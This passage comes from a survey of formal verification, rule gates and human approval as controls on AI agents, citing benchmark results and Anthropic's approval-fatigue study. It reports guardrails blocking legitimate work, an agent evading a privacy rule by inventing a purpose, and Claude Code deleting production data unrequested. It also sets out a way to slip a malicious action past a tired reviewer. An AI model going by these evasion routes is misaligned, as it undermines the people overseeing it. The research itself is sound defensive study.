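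A stricter mode runs only fully verified plans and allows only the calls that the plan permits next. The developers recommend it for high-stakes work, but it is rigid. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, this mode can block the harmless lookup.

### More completed tasks, with an exception

The developers tested Soteria on 207 tasks: the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a test of long jobs with files, documents and a command line. Four models attempted each task once. The comparison included agents with the policy in their prompt and no guardrail, and three other systems. NeMo Guardrails has a language model judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check formal rules during the run. These are the results for the smallest OpenAI model in the test and for the strongest Claude model:

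| Model and tasks | No guardrail, completed | No guardrail, completed without a violation | Best of the three other systems, completed without a violation | Soteria, completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shop | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
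| Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Soteria had no violations with any model, but its developers counted violations with the same formulas that its gate enforces. They also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. The formulas cover only tool calls, so none of the 24 airline formulas requires the customer to say "yes". Failure to get that "yes" accounted for many of the violations in the NOMOS experiments.

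The benchmarks' own scoring of completed tasks is better evidence. Opus completed far more shop tasks with Soteria, probably because the plan specified when to act. With Soteria, it made the expected change in every task that required a change. Without a guardrail, it did so in only 57% of them, and it passed 23 customers to a human colleague after gathering information.

On Toolathlon, the two Claude models completed fewer tasks with Soteria. Opus completed 13 of 43 tasks without a guardrail and 8 with Soteria, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 7 to 4. Many violations on Toolathlon were omissions, such as failing to read a file back, and some deployers would accept these to get more tasks completed.

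Most of the results also come from single runs. When the developers ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a limit of three retries, *Soteria* averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Planning adds a modest delay, with a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per customer message, depending on the model, and about 5 to 8 seconds at the 99th percentile. Cost rose more, because Soteria writes a new plan after each message. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without a guardrail. On Toolathlon, where one plan covers the whole task, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

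### The language model is outside the proof

The developers also added the parts of the system one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini, success | GPT-5.4-mini, violations | Gemini 3 Flash, success | Gemini 3 Flash, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Plan with verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Verification and sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
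| Verification, sub-plans and gate | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone made little difference, and the gate removed the violations. The developers didn't test a gate with an unverified plan, so it is unclear how much the proof adds once a gate is in place.

Unverified plans probably don't explain the 12 violations by GPT-5.4-mini with verification and sub-plans, since nearly all of that model's plans passed when it had sub-plans. Dafny checks the text of a plan, but a language model then reads the plan and chooses the calls. The proof covers only what would happen if the agent followed the plan, and only the gate or the strict mode constrains an agent that doesn't.

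The model can also make a mistake when it writes the plan. If a customer has two reservations and the model plans to cancel the wrong one, the plan can still pass, because the formulas compare the reservation number with earlier lookups and none of them represents what the customer asked for. Some plans leave a decision to the model during the run, such as choosing flights with enough seats. Dafny assumes the answer will meet a stated condition, and Soteria tests whether it does when the answer arrives.

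### Proofs about the checking code

A company could instead verify the code that checks actions, which changes less often than an agent's plans. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a Google system that does this. A language model writes a policy function in Python, which receives facts about a proposed action and returns "allow" or "deny". It also writes a contract for the function. The system resolves ambiguities, with the user's help if available, and tests the code. Nagini, a verifier for Python, then tries to prove the following statement about the function $p$:

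$$\{C_{\mathrm{pre}}\}\ p\ \{C_{\mathrm{post}}\}$$

This means that if the inputs satisfy $C_{\mathrm{pre}}$, the function finishes with a result that satisfies $C_{\mathrm{post}}$. For a rule against emailing outsiders, the contract could require "deny" whenever the list of recipients includes an address outside the company. But at run time a language model compiles that list from the agent's instructions, output and other context. If the model leaves out an outside recipient, the function will allow a forbidden email while still satisfying its proven contract.

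Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, whose attacks include prompt injection and tampering with an agent's memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard cut the average attack success rate from 51.9% to zero, and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks. The proof probably contributed little to stopping the attacks. A baseline that asked a language model whether each action complied also stopped them all, and when the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one by one, the rate reached zero before they got to the verification step.

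That baseline completed only 40.2% of tasks, but the difference may come largely from how VeriGuard responds to a violation. It blocks the tool call, tells the agent which rule it broke and asks for a new plan. When it blocked the call without an explanation, the agent completed 44.6% of tasks. In separate access-control tests, VeriGuard made every decision correctly on questions about hospital databases. On web tasks its accuracy was between 95.1% and 97.2%, and up to about 9% of its refusals were wrong.

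Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, use a proof to reduce the amount of code that people must review. In this Microsoft system, a language model first writes a specification of a policy rule in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It then writes a checking function and a proof that the function agrees with the specification on every input $x$:

$$\mathrm{check}(x)=\mathrm{true}\iff \mathrm{Spec}(x)$$

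One rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Lean checks that the code matches the specification, but a person still has to compare the specification with the policy. The checks run while the agent is reasoning, and any call that changes data waits for the result.

On the telecoms tasks of τ²-bench, with the customer's information supplied at the start, the open model Qwen3-30B succeeded in 32.2% of attempts without checks, 83.8% with the Lean checks and 87.7% with Python checks that people had validated. The Lean proofs therefore replaced most of the human checking of code, with a success rate only 3.9 percentage points lower than with the Python checks.

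Neither figure measures the effect of the company's policy alone. With Python checks drawn only from the policy document, the success rate was 42.1%. The rest of the gain came from rules that Bhat and colleagues added after studying other runs, and from a small model that identified which tool calls each request needed. One added rule requires a data top-up of exactly 2 GB, although the policy allows any amount up to 2 GB. That rule fits the benchmark's scoring, but a company might not want it.

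The checks can also block legitimate work when the policy is vague. On AgentSafetyBench, a test of unsafe behaviour by agents, the checks raised the safety score from 48.8% to 72.3%, but the agent's helpfulness score on tasks it could complete safely fell from 98.2% to 89.3%.

### What the proofs assume

Each verifier establishes something different, and each relies on parts of the system that it does not examine:

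| System | What the verifier establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Soteria | Every run that follows the plan satisfies the formulas | Tools keep their contracts, and the formulas match the policy |
| VeriGuard | The policy function satisfies its contract | The contract matches the policy, and the model supplies the right facts |
| interwhen, with Lean | The checking function agrees with its specification | The specification matches the policy, and the system reads the agent's actions correctly |

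Tests supported the last assumption about interwhen. Ordinary code reads the arguments of tool calls, and Bhat and colleagues found no errors in 14,587 calls. They also found none in 398 values that a small model extracted from customers' messages. VeriGuard's model may have to interpret longer or hostile text, and could then make more errors.

If a tool breaks its contract, Soteria can detect this only after the call has run, by which time the tool may have changed the wrong record. It may not detect an incorrect formula at all. For example, the airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula that *Soteria* prints accepts either amount, and a companion formula accepts either kind of disruption. A plan to pay three passengers a total of $300 for a delay could therefore pass both, although the policy allows only $150.

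All three systems also depend on facts staying true until the agent acts on them. Soteria's proof covers every result that a tool might return, so a change to a booking after the model writes the plan doesn't by itself make the plan invalid. But a fact can still change between a check and the action that relies on it. Suppose a booking is 23 hours and 58 minutes old when the agent calls `Hours-Diff`. The customer takes five minutes to answer a question, and the agent then cancels. The trace satisfies the formula, which requires only that an earlier check returned 24 hours or less, but the booking is now too old to cancel.

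Repeating the check just before the cancellation would shorten the gap without closing it. To close it, the booking system would have to check the age and cancel the reservation in one operation. An airline can build that into its own booking system, but usually not into a tool that another company runs.

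## Human review of rules translated by a model

Soteria, VeriGuard and interwhen can prove properties of rules, but someone still has to confirm that the rules match the policy's meaning. A long policy can produce hundreds of lines of logic, and few people who understand the policy can also read that logic.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks service uses a model to draft rules, which a person can inspect and test before use. Amazon designed it to check a chatbot's answers, such as a claim that a customer qualifies for a refund, but researchers have also used its rules in a gate that allows or blocks tool calls.

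### How a document becomes variables and rules

An, Bayless and colleagues describe the translation in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The service splits the document into passages. For each passage, a language model picks out the statements it can formalise and writes variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers. If the result contains an error such as bad syntax, the model receives the error and tries again. The service then combines the passages and merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. A mistake at this stage could make individually correct rules wrong, for example by treating "order date" and "delivery date" as one variable.

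The paper's example is a park's price list. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. One rule becomes:

```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
```

This means "if it is low season, the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee". Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy credits for $0.60 each. Each credit is worth $1 towards up to half the fee, but using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense".

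A senior asks a chatbot whether $35.40 is enough to enter a park in the low season, and it answers no. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both accepted that answer. The solver found that $35.40 is enough if the visitor uses 15 credits, which brings the price to $32.13 before tax and $35.34 after it. But this calculation taxes only what the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.13, the total would be $35.94, more than the visitor has. The solver's arithmetic is correct under both readings, and only the park can say which one it meant.

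### What the reviewer can inspect

The service describes each variable in ordinary language. Experts can read the rules in SMT-LIB, and other reviewers can read them as English sentences. The software builds these sentences from fixed templates such as "if … then …", so no model can introduce a new mistake at this point. Reviewers can comment in ordinary language, but a model then changes the rules, and those changes need review too. An and colleagues say that inspection gives strong guarantees when somebody reads every rule carefully, but that this is hard when many complex rules interact.

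A linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns, flags contradictory rules, groups of rules with no connection to the rest, and unused variables. Unused variables may get less attention than they deserve. If the model created `deliveryDate` and no rule mentions it, a rule about delivery may be missing, and a reviewer who deletes the variable to clear the warning also removes the sign of that gap.

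Reviewers can also write tests, each of which pairs a statement, or a question and its answer, with the verdict the reviewer expects. The verdict is "valid" if the statement follows from the rules, "invalid" if it contradicts them and "satisfiable" if the rules leave it open. A test can fail because the rules are wrong or because the model mistranslated the test. To rule out mistranslation, the service can have the solver generate test cases directly from the rules. The verdict is then certain to match what the rules imply, so if the reviewer disagrees with it, the rules are wrong.

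### What the 99% figure measures

An and colleagues report "soundness" above 99%. They define it as $1-r$, where $r$ is the share of all decisions in which the service wrongly approves an answer. These are some of the results on ConditionalQA-logic, a test set with 1,131 valid answers and 558 others:

| Method | Valid answers approved | Other answers approved | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
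| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% |

A system that approved nothing would score 100% on soundness, so the measure favours cautious systems. The share of wrong answers among those each method approved was 5.6%, 7.8% and 7.3%, and these figures differ much less than the soundness scores do. In its strictest setting, the service approved only 14.9% of the valid answers. That may be acceptable if refused answers go to staff, but staff would then handle most of the correct answers too.

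The test also counts verdicts on answers. A wrong verdict can come from a bad translation of either the policy or the answer, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how many policy rules the model translated correctly.

### A rule that is too loose

Winston, Winston and Just (2026) give better evidence on the rules themselves in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*. They translated the 1,242-word airline policy of τ²-bench into solver constraints for a gate. When they simply asked a model for the logic, its output contained syntax errors and undefined symbols. Letting the model repair its errors fixed the syntax, but the result was only 50 to 60 lines long and left out many essential constraints. Amazon's service produced about 600 lines, which a language model judged to cover about 95% of the policy.

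Many of those rules were too loose. The one on cancellations had this form:

$$\mathrm{bookedWithin24h}\rightarrow\mathrm{mayCancel}$$

People who read "you may cancel within 24 hours" understand that they may not cancel later, unless some other ground applies. The formula has no such implication. For a booking three days old, it is true whether or not $\mathrm{mayCancel}$ is true. The gate allows a call whenever the solver can find some way for the call and the rules to be compatible, so it let forbidden cancellations through. The repair is to add the other direction:

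$$\mathrm{mayCancel}\rightarrow(\mathrm{bookedWithin24h}\vee\mathrm{otherGround})$$

This mistake would be hard to spot in the template English. "If the booking was made within 24 hours, then cancellation is allowed" looks right because the reader assumes that cancellation is otherwise not allowed, which the rule leaves out. A test would quickly reveal the mistake, because a reviewer who expects "invalid" for cancelling a three-day-old booking would get "satisfiable".

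The same loose rule would do less harm in Amazon's own use, where the service approves a claim only if it follows from the rules. The claim "this customer may cancel" would not follow. A gate could likewise allow only calls that the rules positively permit. Gaps in the rules would then block legitimate work. People tend to report blocked work, but they may not notice a forbidden cancellation that goes through.

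Winston and colleagues then tuned the rules by hand, using benchmark runs to help find mistakes. They defined missing variables, added time conversions and tightened loose implications. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the gate cut the share of data-changing calls that were invalid from roughly half to 29%. The agent also made fewer correct changes, and its overall success rate barely changed. It did become more consistent. Requiring four successes in a row instead of one lowered its success rate by 26% with the gate and by 40% without it. Because the rules were tuned on the benchmark, they would probably do somewhat worse on new requests. Bad rules may not explain all the remaining invalid calls, because a model also has to extract the facts that the solver checks.

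### Missing rules

Results from AgentSpec, Wang, Poskitt and Sun's language for runtime rules, give a sense of how errors divide between wrong rules and missing ones. Rules that a model wrote for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment, had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Nearly everything the rules flagged was a real risk, but they missed about 29% of the risks.

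Models can miss most of the requirements in a document. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, had models extract security requirements from a company's design documents and compared the results with lists written by security engineers. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the requirements for a human resources application and 19.4% for a security operations centre. On the security operations documents, every requirement that Claude Sonnet 3.5 extracted was correct, but it found only 2.8% of them. A reviewer who checked its output line by line would have found no errors. These are old models, and current ones would probably find more.

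Missing rules are harder for a reviewer to spot than wrong ones, which the reviewer can read and dispute. To notice a missing rule, the reviewer has to remember the policy sentence and realise that no rule corresponds to it, which is less likely when the list of rules is long and tidy. Generated tests help little, because the solver builds them from the existing rules.

It is therefore better for reviewers to start from the policy and check which rules enforce each sentence. Software can list these rules if each one records the sentence it came from. If a sentence has no rule, reviewers need to decide whether the model overlooked it or whether only a person can judge it. The loose cancellation rule would still pass this check because its sentence does have a rule, so reviewers also need tests to find sentences that the model translated only partly.

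### "Refunds within 30 days"

Some errors arise because the policy has two reasonable meanings. Suppose a shop offers "refunds within 30 days". Let $p$ be the day of purchase, $d$ the day of delivery and $q$ the day on which the customer asks for the refund. One model counts from purchase and another from delivery:

$$\mathrm{refund}\rightarrow q-p\le 30 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{refund}\rightarrow q-d\le 30$$

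Each formula is consistent, and a linter would accept either. To find out which one the shop wants, software can ask a solver for a case that the delivery rule allows and the purchase rule forbids:

$$q-d\le 30\ \wedge\ q-p>30$$

One solution is $p=0$, $d=10$ and $q=35$. The software can then ask the owner of the refund policy: "A customer bought a kettle on 1 March, received it on 11 March and asked for a refund on 5 April. Should the agent pay it?" If the answer is yes, the purchase rule is wrong, and if it is no, the delivery rule is wrong. One question is enough because a delivery never comes before the purchase, so the purchase rule can't allow a refund that the delivery rule forbids.

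When the models in Amazon's service translate an answer differently, the service shows two translations and a case that is possible under one and impossible under the other. Searching for such a case also works for policy rules.

However, the solver can only distinguish between readings that somebody has written down. The shop may count from the last parcel of a split order, or count only working days, and the answer to the kettle question would not reveal either. A "yes" would also fit a 60-day window. The reviewer answers one easy question instead of reading two formulas, but the method still needs the right second formula.

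### Translating the policy several times

One way to get other readings is to translate the same text repeatedly. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, ask a model for ten translations and use a solver to group the ones that are logically equivalent. They measure the disagreement by entropy. If group $i$ has probability $P_i$, then:

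$$SE=-\sum_i P_i\log P_i$$

If each translation counts equally, a nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.33 and a five-to-five split has an entropy of 0.69. When entropy is low, Hou and colleagues take the largest group. When it is moderate, they have a model choose between the two largest groups, and when it is high, they combine the two or discard the example. They train a smaller model on the translations they keep, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

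Agreement among translations was a weak guide to correctness. In one test of the trained model, a randomly chosen translation was correct 24.1% of the time, and one from the largest group of agreeing translations was correct 25.9% of the time. At least one of the ten translations was correct in only 31.5% of cases, so voting could not have selected a correct one in the rest. The test used a small model and FOLIO, a collection of logic problems, and a stronger model translating company policies could score quite differently.

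If nine translations of a rule count the 30 days from purchase and one counts from delivery, a majority vote discards the only sign that the rule's wording is ambiguous. The owner may well have meant delivery. It seems better to show the owner a case where the translations give different results, even when only one in ten disagrees, although some disagreements will be plain mistakes and waste the owner's time. Repeating the translation also can't reveal a misreading that all ten versions share.

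### Comparing two kinds of description

In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) try to make the comparison more independent by having a model describe the same procedure in two forms. One is a list of checks on the trace for a particular task, such as "the agent checks the inventory before it assigns a warehouse picker". The other is a general model of the procedure that specifies when each tool is available and what it changes. The solver looks for traces that satisfy one and violate the other.

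Suppose the procedure allows a new purchase only if the item is out of stock, and the task concerns a monitor that is in stock. If the checks lack a ban on purchase orders, the solver can return a trace in which the agent checks the inventory, assigns the picker and then orders another monitor. The general model forbids that purchase, so one of the two descriptions is wrong. A language model decides which to repair, and the search starts again. The solver also looks for checks that are too strict. Cases still unresolved after five rounds go to a person.

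Anand and colleagues used the method to write test cases for agents, which a company could also use to test its gate. The method generated 703 cases and kept 285 (41%). For the longest document in the study, a 16,644-word airline cabin-safety manual, it kept 43 of 164. The researchers did not review the unresolved cases, so they saved some of the human work by dropping the harder ones. A company can't do the same with its rules, because it still needs the clauses that are difficult to translate, even though a benchmark can leave them out.

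Anand and colleagues inspected every case that the solver accepted. They removed a few, mostly for technical reasons such as requiring an exact string, and found none in which the model had made the same mistake in both descriptions. This is the most encouraging result among these methods. But GPT-5.4 wrote both descriptions from the same text, so it could still misread "30 days" the same way in both, and the solver would find no conflict. The solver would also miss a conflict that needs more than 16 steps to appear. Anand and colleagues say that the method doesn't certify that either description matches the manual.

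### Cedar rules for tool calls

Amazon's Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, can govern the tool calls themselves. A Cedar rule permits or forbids a request based on who makes it, what action they want, what the action affects and any further context. Amazon uses Cedar for the policy feature of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for agents. *AutoCedar* (2026), a paper on generating Cedar rules, cites a May 2026 post in which Amazon explains the choice.

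In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write Cedar rules from an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records. Other researchers had coded 23 of those rules by hand. Cedar's own tools check each draft for syntax errors, references to things that don't exist, conflicting rules and rules that can have no effect. A second language model then judges whether the draft matches the policy. The authors work for Sondera, which has released the software for enforcing these rules.

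Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the finished rules. Cedar blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and all 99 of the adversarial ones. A gate that forbade every change would have produced nearly the same results. Many of the blocks may be correct, since the policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before each change, and the two rules about this fired more often than any others. But a recorded agent can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, and the researchers didn't measure how many tasks a live agent could finish. The rules had passed the checks for conflicts and emptiness, but those checks can't show whether a hospital would want a gate this strict.

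Checking that a rule is consistent and not empty can't detect that it is too narrow. An earlier version of the privacy rule listed forbidden purposes for opening a record, so an agent could get past it by inventing a purpose such as "quality improvement". The current version accepts only "patient care", but both versions pass the checks.

Cedar is readable, which helps reviewers, but it doesn't store earlier steps. Rules about confirmation therefore depend on facts that other software works out from the trace. Shortened, one of them looks like this:

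```
forbid(principal, action, resource)
when {
  context.tool == "post_medication_request" &&
  context.session.pending_write_confirmed == false
};
```

A nurse or a lawyer could follow most of this Cedar rule. The difficult part is how the software sets `pending_write_confirmed`, which happens in ordinary program code outside the rule. That code determines whether "yes, but change the dose" counts as confirmation, so a person who approves the rule has not reviewed that choice.

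### How long does review take?

There is little evidence on how long review takes beyond the few hours per set of tasks that Soteria's developers reported. In the Policy-as-Prompt study, security engineers requested changes to both generated policies and deployed them after "minimal changes". Kholkar and Ahuja say this saved time but give no figure. If those drafts were as incomplete as the extraction results suggest, a quick review may also have been poor. *The economics of AI verification*, by Amazon's Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), claims that formal checks control agents' actions "at a fraction of the cost of manual QA", but Amazon sells the checks.

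No one seems to have published measurements of how often companies change the policies behind their agents' rules, or how long governance boards delay those changes. The usual complaint that review boards can't keep up with agents is plausible but hasn't been quantified.

The effect of a delay in review depends on the change. If a shop extends its refund window from 30 days to 60, the agent turns away customers who now qualify until the review is finished. If the shop shortens the window to 14 days, the gate keeps allowing refunds that the policy now forbids. A company could block the affected calls in the meantime or send them to a person, and it should probably decide which before the first urgent change.

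Solvers could shorten the review of changes. When a model regenerates the rules after a policy edit, it may rephrase all of them, and a text comparison will show hundreds of differences. An equivalence check can set aside the rules whose meaning has not changed. For the others, the solver can produce cases that the old and new versions treat differently, such as a refund on day 20. Corrections also have to carry over when the rules are regenerated. In Kholkar and Ahuja's process, engineers can edit the final prompt without changing the extracted policy, so the same mistake could return in the next version.

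### A cost, or a decision?

The case for automating review is strong but limited. Hand-written rules also leave gaps, as when only 23 of the 88 rules were coded, and Yu and colleagues argue that they only move the bottleneck from the model to the engineer. A person who has to approve hundreds of formulas will probably stop reading them carefully, as people can with approval prompts for single actions. Much of the work also needs no human judgement. For instance, Bhat and colleagues leave people to check a generated specification for conflicting rules, but a solver can do most of that.

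Matching the policy is different, because the policy is often ambiguous. Even a better model could not tell from "refunds within 30 days" which date the shop counts from. It could guess from what most shops do, and would often be right, but the agent would then enforce a practice that nobody at the shop had chosen. The choice affects what the shop pays out and what customers can expect, so whoever is responsible for the refund policy should make it. In many companies, the engineer configuring the gate will make it instead.

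The number of rules that a person reads is a poor measure of review. A company could automate nearly all of the reading and still have people make every important decision, provided that the separating cases and the list of unenforced sentences reach the right people. We don't know whether they would catch more errors this way than by reading the rules, but it would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could plant wrong and missing rules in a policy, give reviewers one method or the other, and count the errors they find. A company can already keep each answer as a test. Every later version of the rules would then have to handle the kettle bought on 1 March correctly, and if the shop changed its mind, somebody would have to change the test deliberately.

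## Human approval of an agent's actions: the Claude Code study

Someone who approves an agent's actions one at a time may face dozens of questions an hour while trying to do other work, whereas the owner of a refund policy can spend an afternoon on the kettle question. In the refund formula, $\mathrm{approve}(m,o,x)$ becomes true when the manager clicks the button, even if the manager has not read the request.

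Anthropic tested how often people catch a dangerous request from Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in Manual mode Claude Code waits for the user to allow or refuse most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

### One dangerous command in a routine session

For the study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic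 also put the same commands through auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other cells follow by subtraction. The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the check blocked 89%. With this many testers, chance could move the testers' figure by only about two percentage points either way. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have blocked 943 commands, six more than the check alone.

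The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, though Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in each tester's session. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start. Either way, fatigue is the smaller part of the problem, because testers early in a session still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

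### How much the study can support

The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so a programmer whose own database is at stake would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was watching them, and they had no product deadline. The 13.6% probably understates how often real users catch such commands, but nobody can say by how much.

Anthropic sells the product and published the results in the same post that announced auto mode as the new default. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as claiming, before the results appeared, that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". Wu may already have seen the data, and an outside vendor recorded the decisions. But the post doesn't list the dangerous commands or identify who chose them, and the check would score better on commands similar to those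 Anthropic had in mind when building it. The study also gives no false positive rate for the routine commands in the same sessions, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Even so, the ranking is probably right for commands this dangerous. To match the check, real users would have to block them more than six times as often as the testers did.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Claude Code caused harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode,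 the percentage for auto mode would be lower even if it were no safer.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code accept 97% of approval prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

As with the recruiter who overrides only 1% of an agent's recommendations, the rate alone doesn't show how carefully users check commands. It could have risen from 93% to 97% because users were tired, because better models proposed fewer bad commands, or for both reasons.

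Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules cover whole programming languages, for example by allowing any Python command. Since a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere, such a rule allows almost anything.

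In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners why they approve an agent's actions the way they do. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another, with three hours left before a deadline, would read nothing and only test whether the result worked.

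Scrutiny also depends on the request. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents say they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% say they do so when a request is unexpected. The commands planted in Anthropic's test were clearly dangerous and should have drawn more scrutiny, but testers blocked only about one in six, even early in a session. The two groups were different people in different settings, and the survey recruited volunteers through professional networks and social media, but practitioners probably overestimate how carefully they read requests.

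### Why users reject plans

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. People probably give better answers about plans, because a plan is in language they can follow and concerns things they have opinions about, such as which parts of a program to change. Judging a shell command takes technical knowledge and some idea of what the agent is trying to do at that moment.

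But 39% measures disagreement, and most of it may have nothing to do with danger. Users can reject a plan just to ask for changes. A plan for a large task also leaves more room for disagreement than a command that lists the files in a folder, and users who ask to see plans may be more careful. Anthropic could separate these explanations by planting a dangerous step in some plans, as it did with the commands, but it reports no such test.

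A good plan can also lead to a bad action. Someone who approves "build the project and run the tests" can't see that a downloaded component will read a password file during the build. As with *Soteria*'s proofs, approval of a plan covers only an agent that follows it. It makes sense for a person to set the goal and the limits, and for a gate to enforce those limits. For example, a gate can enforce "change only the payments code" by checking each file path against it.

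### A reviewer who is reliable up to a point

If attention runs out, sending more actions to a person can make the system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of $C$ requests and then declines. The probability of catching a dangerous action at request number $\ell$ is:

$$r(\ell)=\max\big(0.2,\ 1-0.02\cdot\max(0,\ \ell-C)\big)$$

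A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfect at request 25. The probability falls to $1-0.02\times20=0.6$ at request 45 and to 0.2 at request 65, where it stays.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and every tenth one is dangerous. If a gate escalates them all to the reviewer, the expected number of dangerous actions caught is:

$$1+1+0.9+0.7+0.5+0.3+4\times0.2=5.2$$

A more selective gate escalates 40 actions and runs the other 60 without asking. How well it does depends on which 40 it picks:

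| What the gate escalates | Dangerous actions the reviewer sees | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 actions | 10 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 40 actions, chosen well | 8 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| 40 actions, chosen at random | 4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |

The dangerous actions are again evenly spaced among those escalated. Escalating the 40 well-chosen actions works better than escalating every action, even though two dangerous actions run without review, because the reviewer is fresher for the other eight. Escalating the 40 random ones works worse than escalating everything. Asking the reviewer less often helps only if the gate identifies risky actions reasonably well.

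In Turan's own simulation of 125 actions by coding agents, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 let 57% of the dangerous actions through when every action was escalated. The best setting escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the gate escalates 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless ones is enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. If it escalates 26%, the attack begins to succeed only after the attacker adds about 100.

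Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, and acknowledges that this assumption is why full escalation does worse than partial escalation in the simulation. No human raters took part. Instead, three language-model personas labelled the actions to show how much reviewers might disagree about risk, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The simulation treats Turan's own labels as correct. They class 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

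Anthropic's data support the decline in the curve but not its starting point. Suppose the reviewer in the example catches 17% of dangerous actions among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. The reviewer then catches about 1.1 of the ten dangerous actions under full escalation and about 1.4 when shown only the 40 well-chosen requests. More than eight of the ten get through either way, so the number of prompts hardly matters with a reviewer like this.

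### Fewer prompts, worse answers

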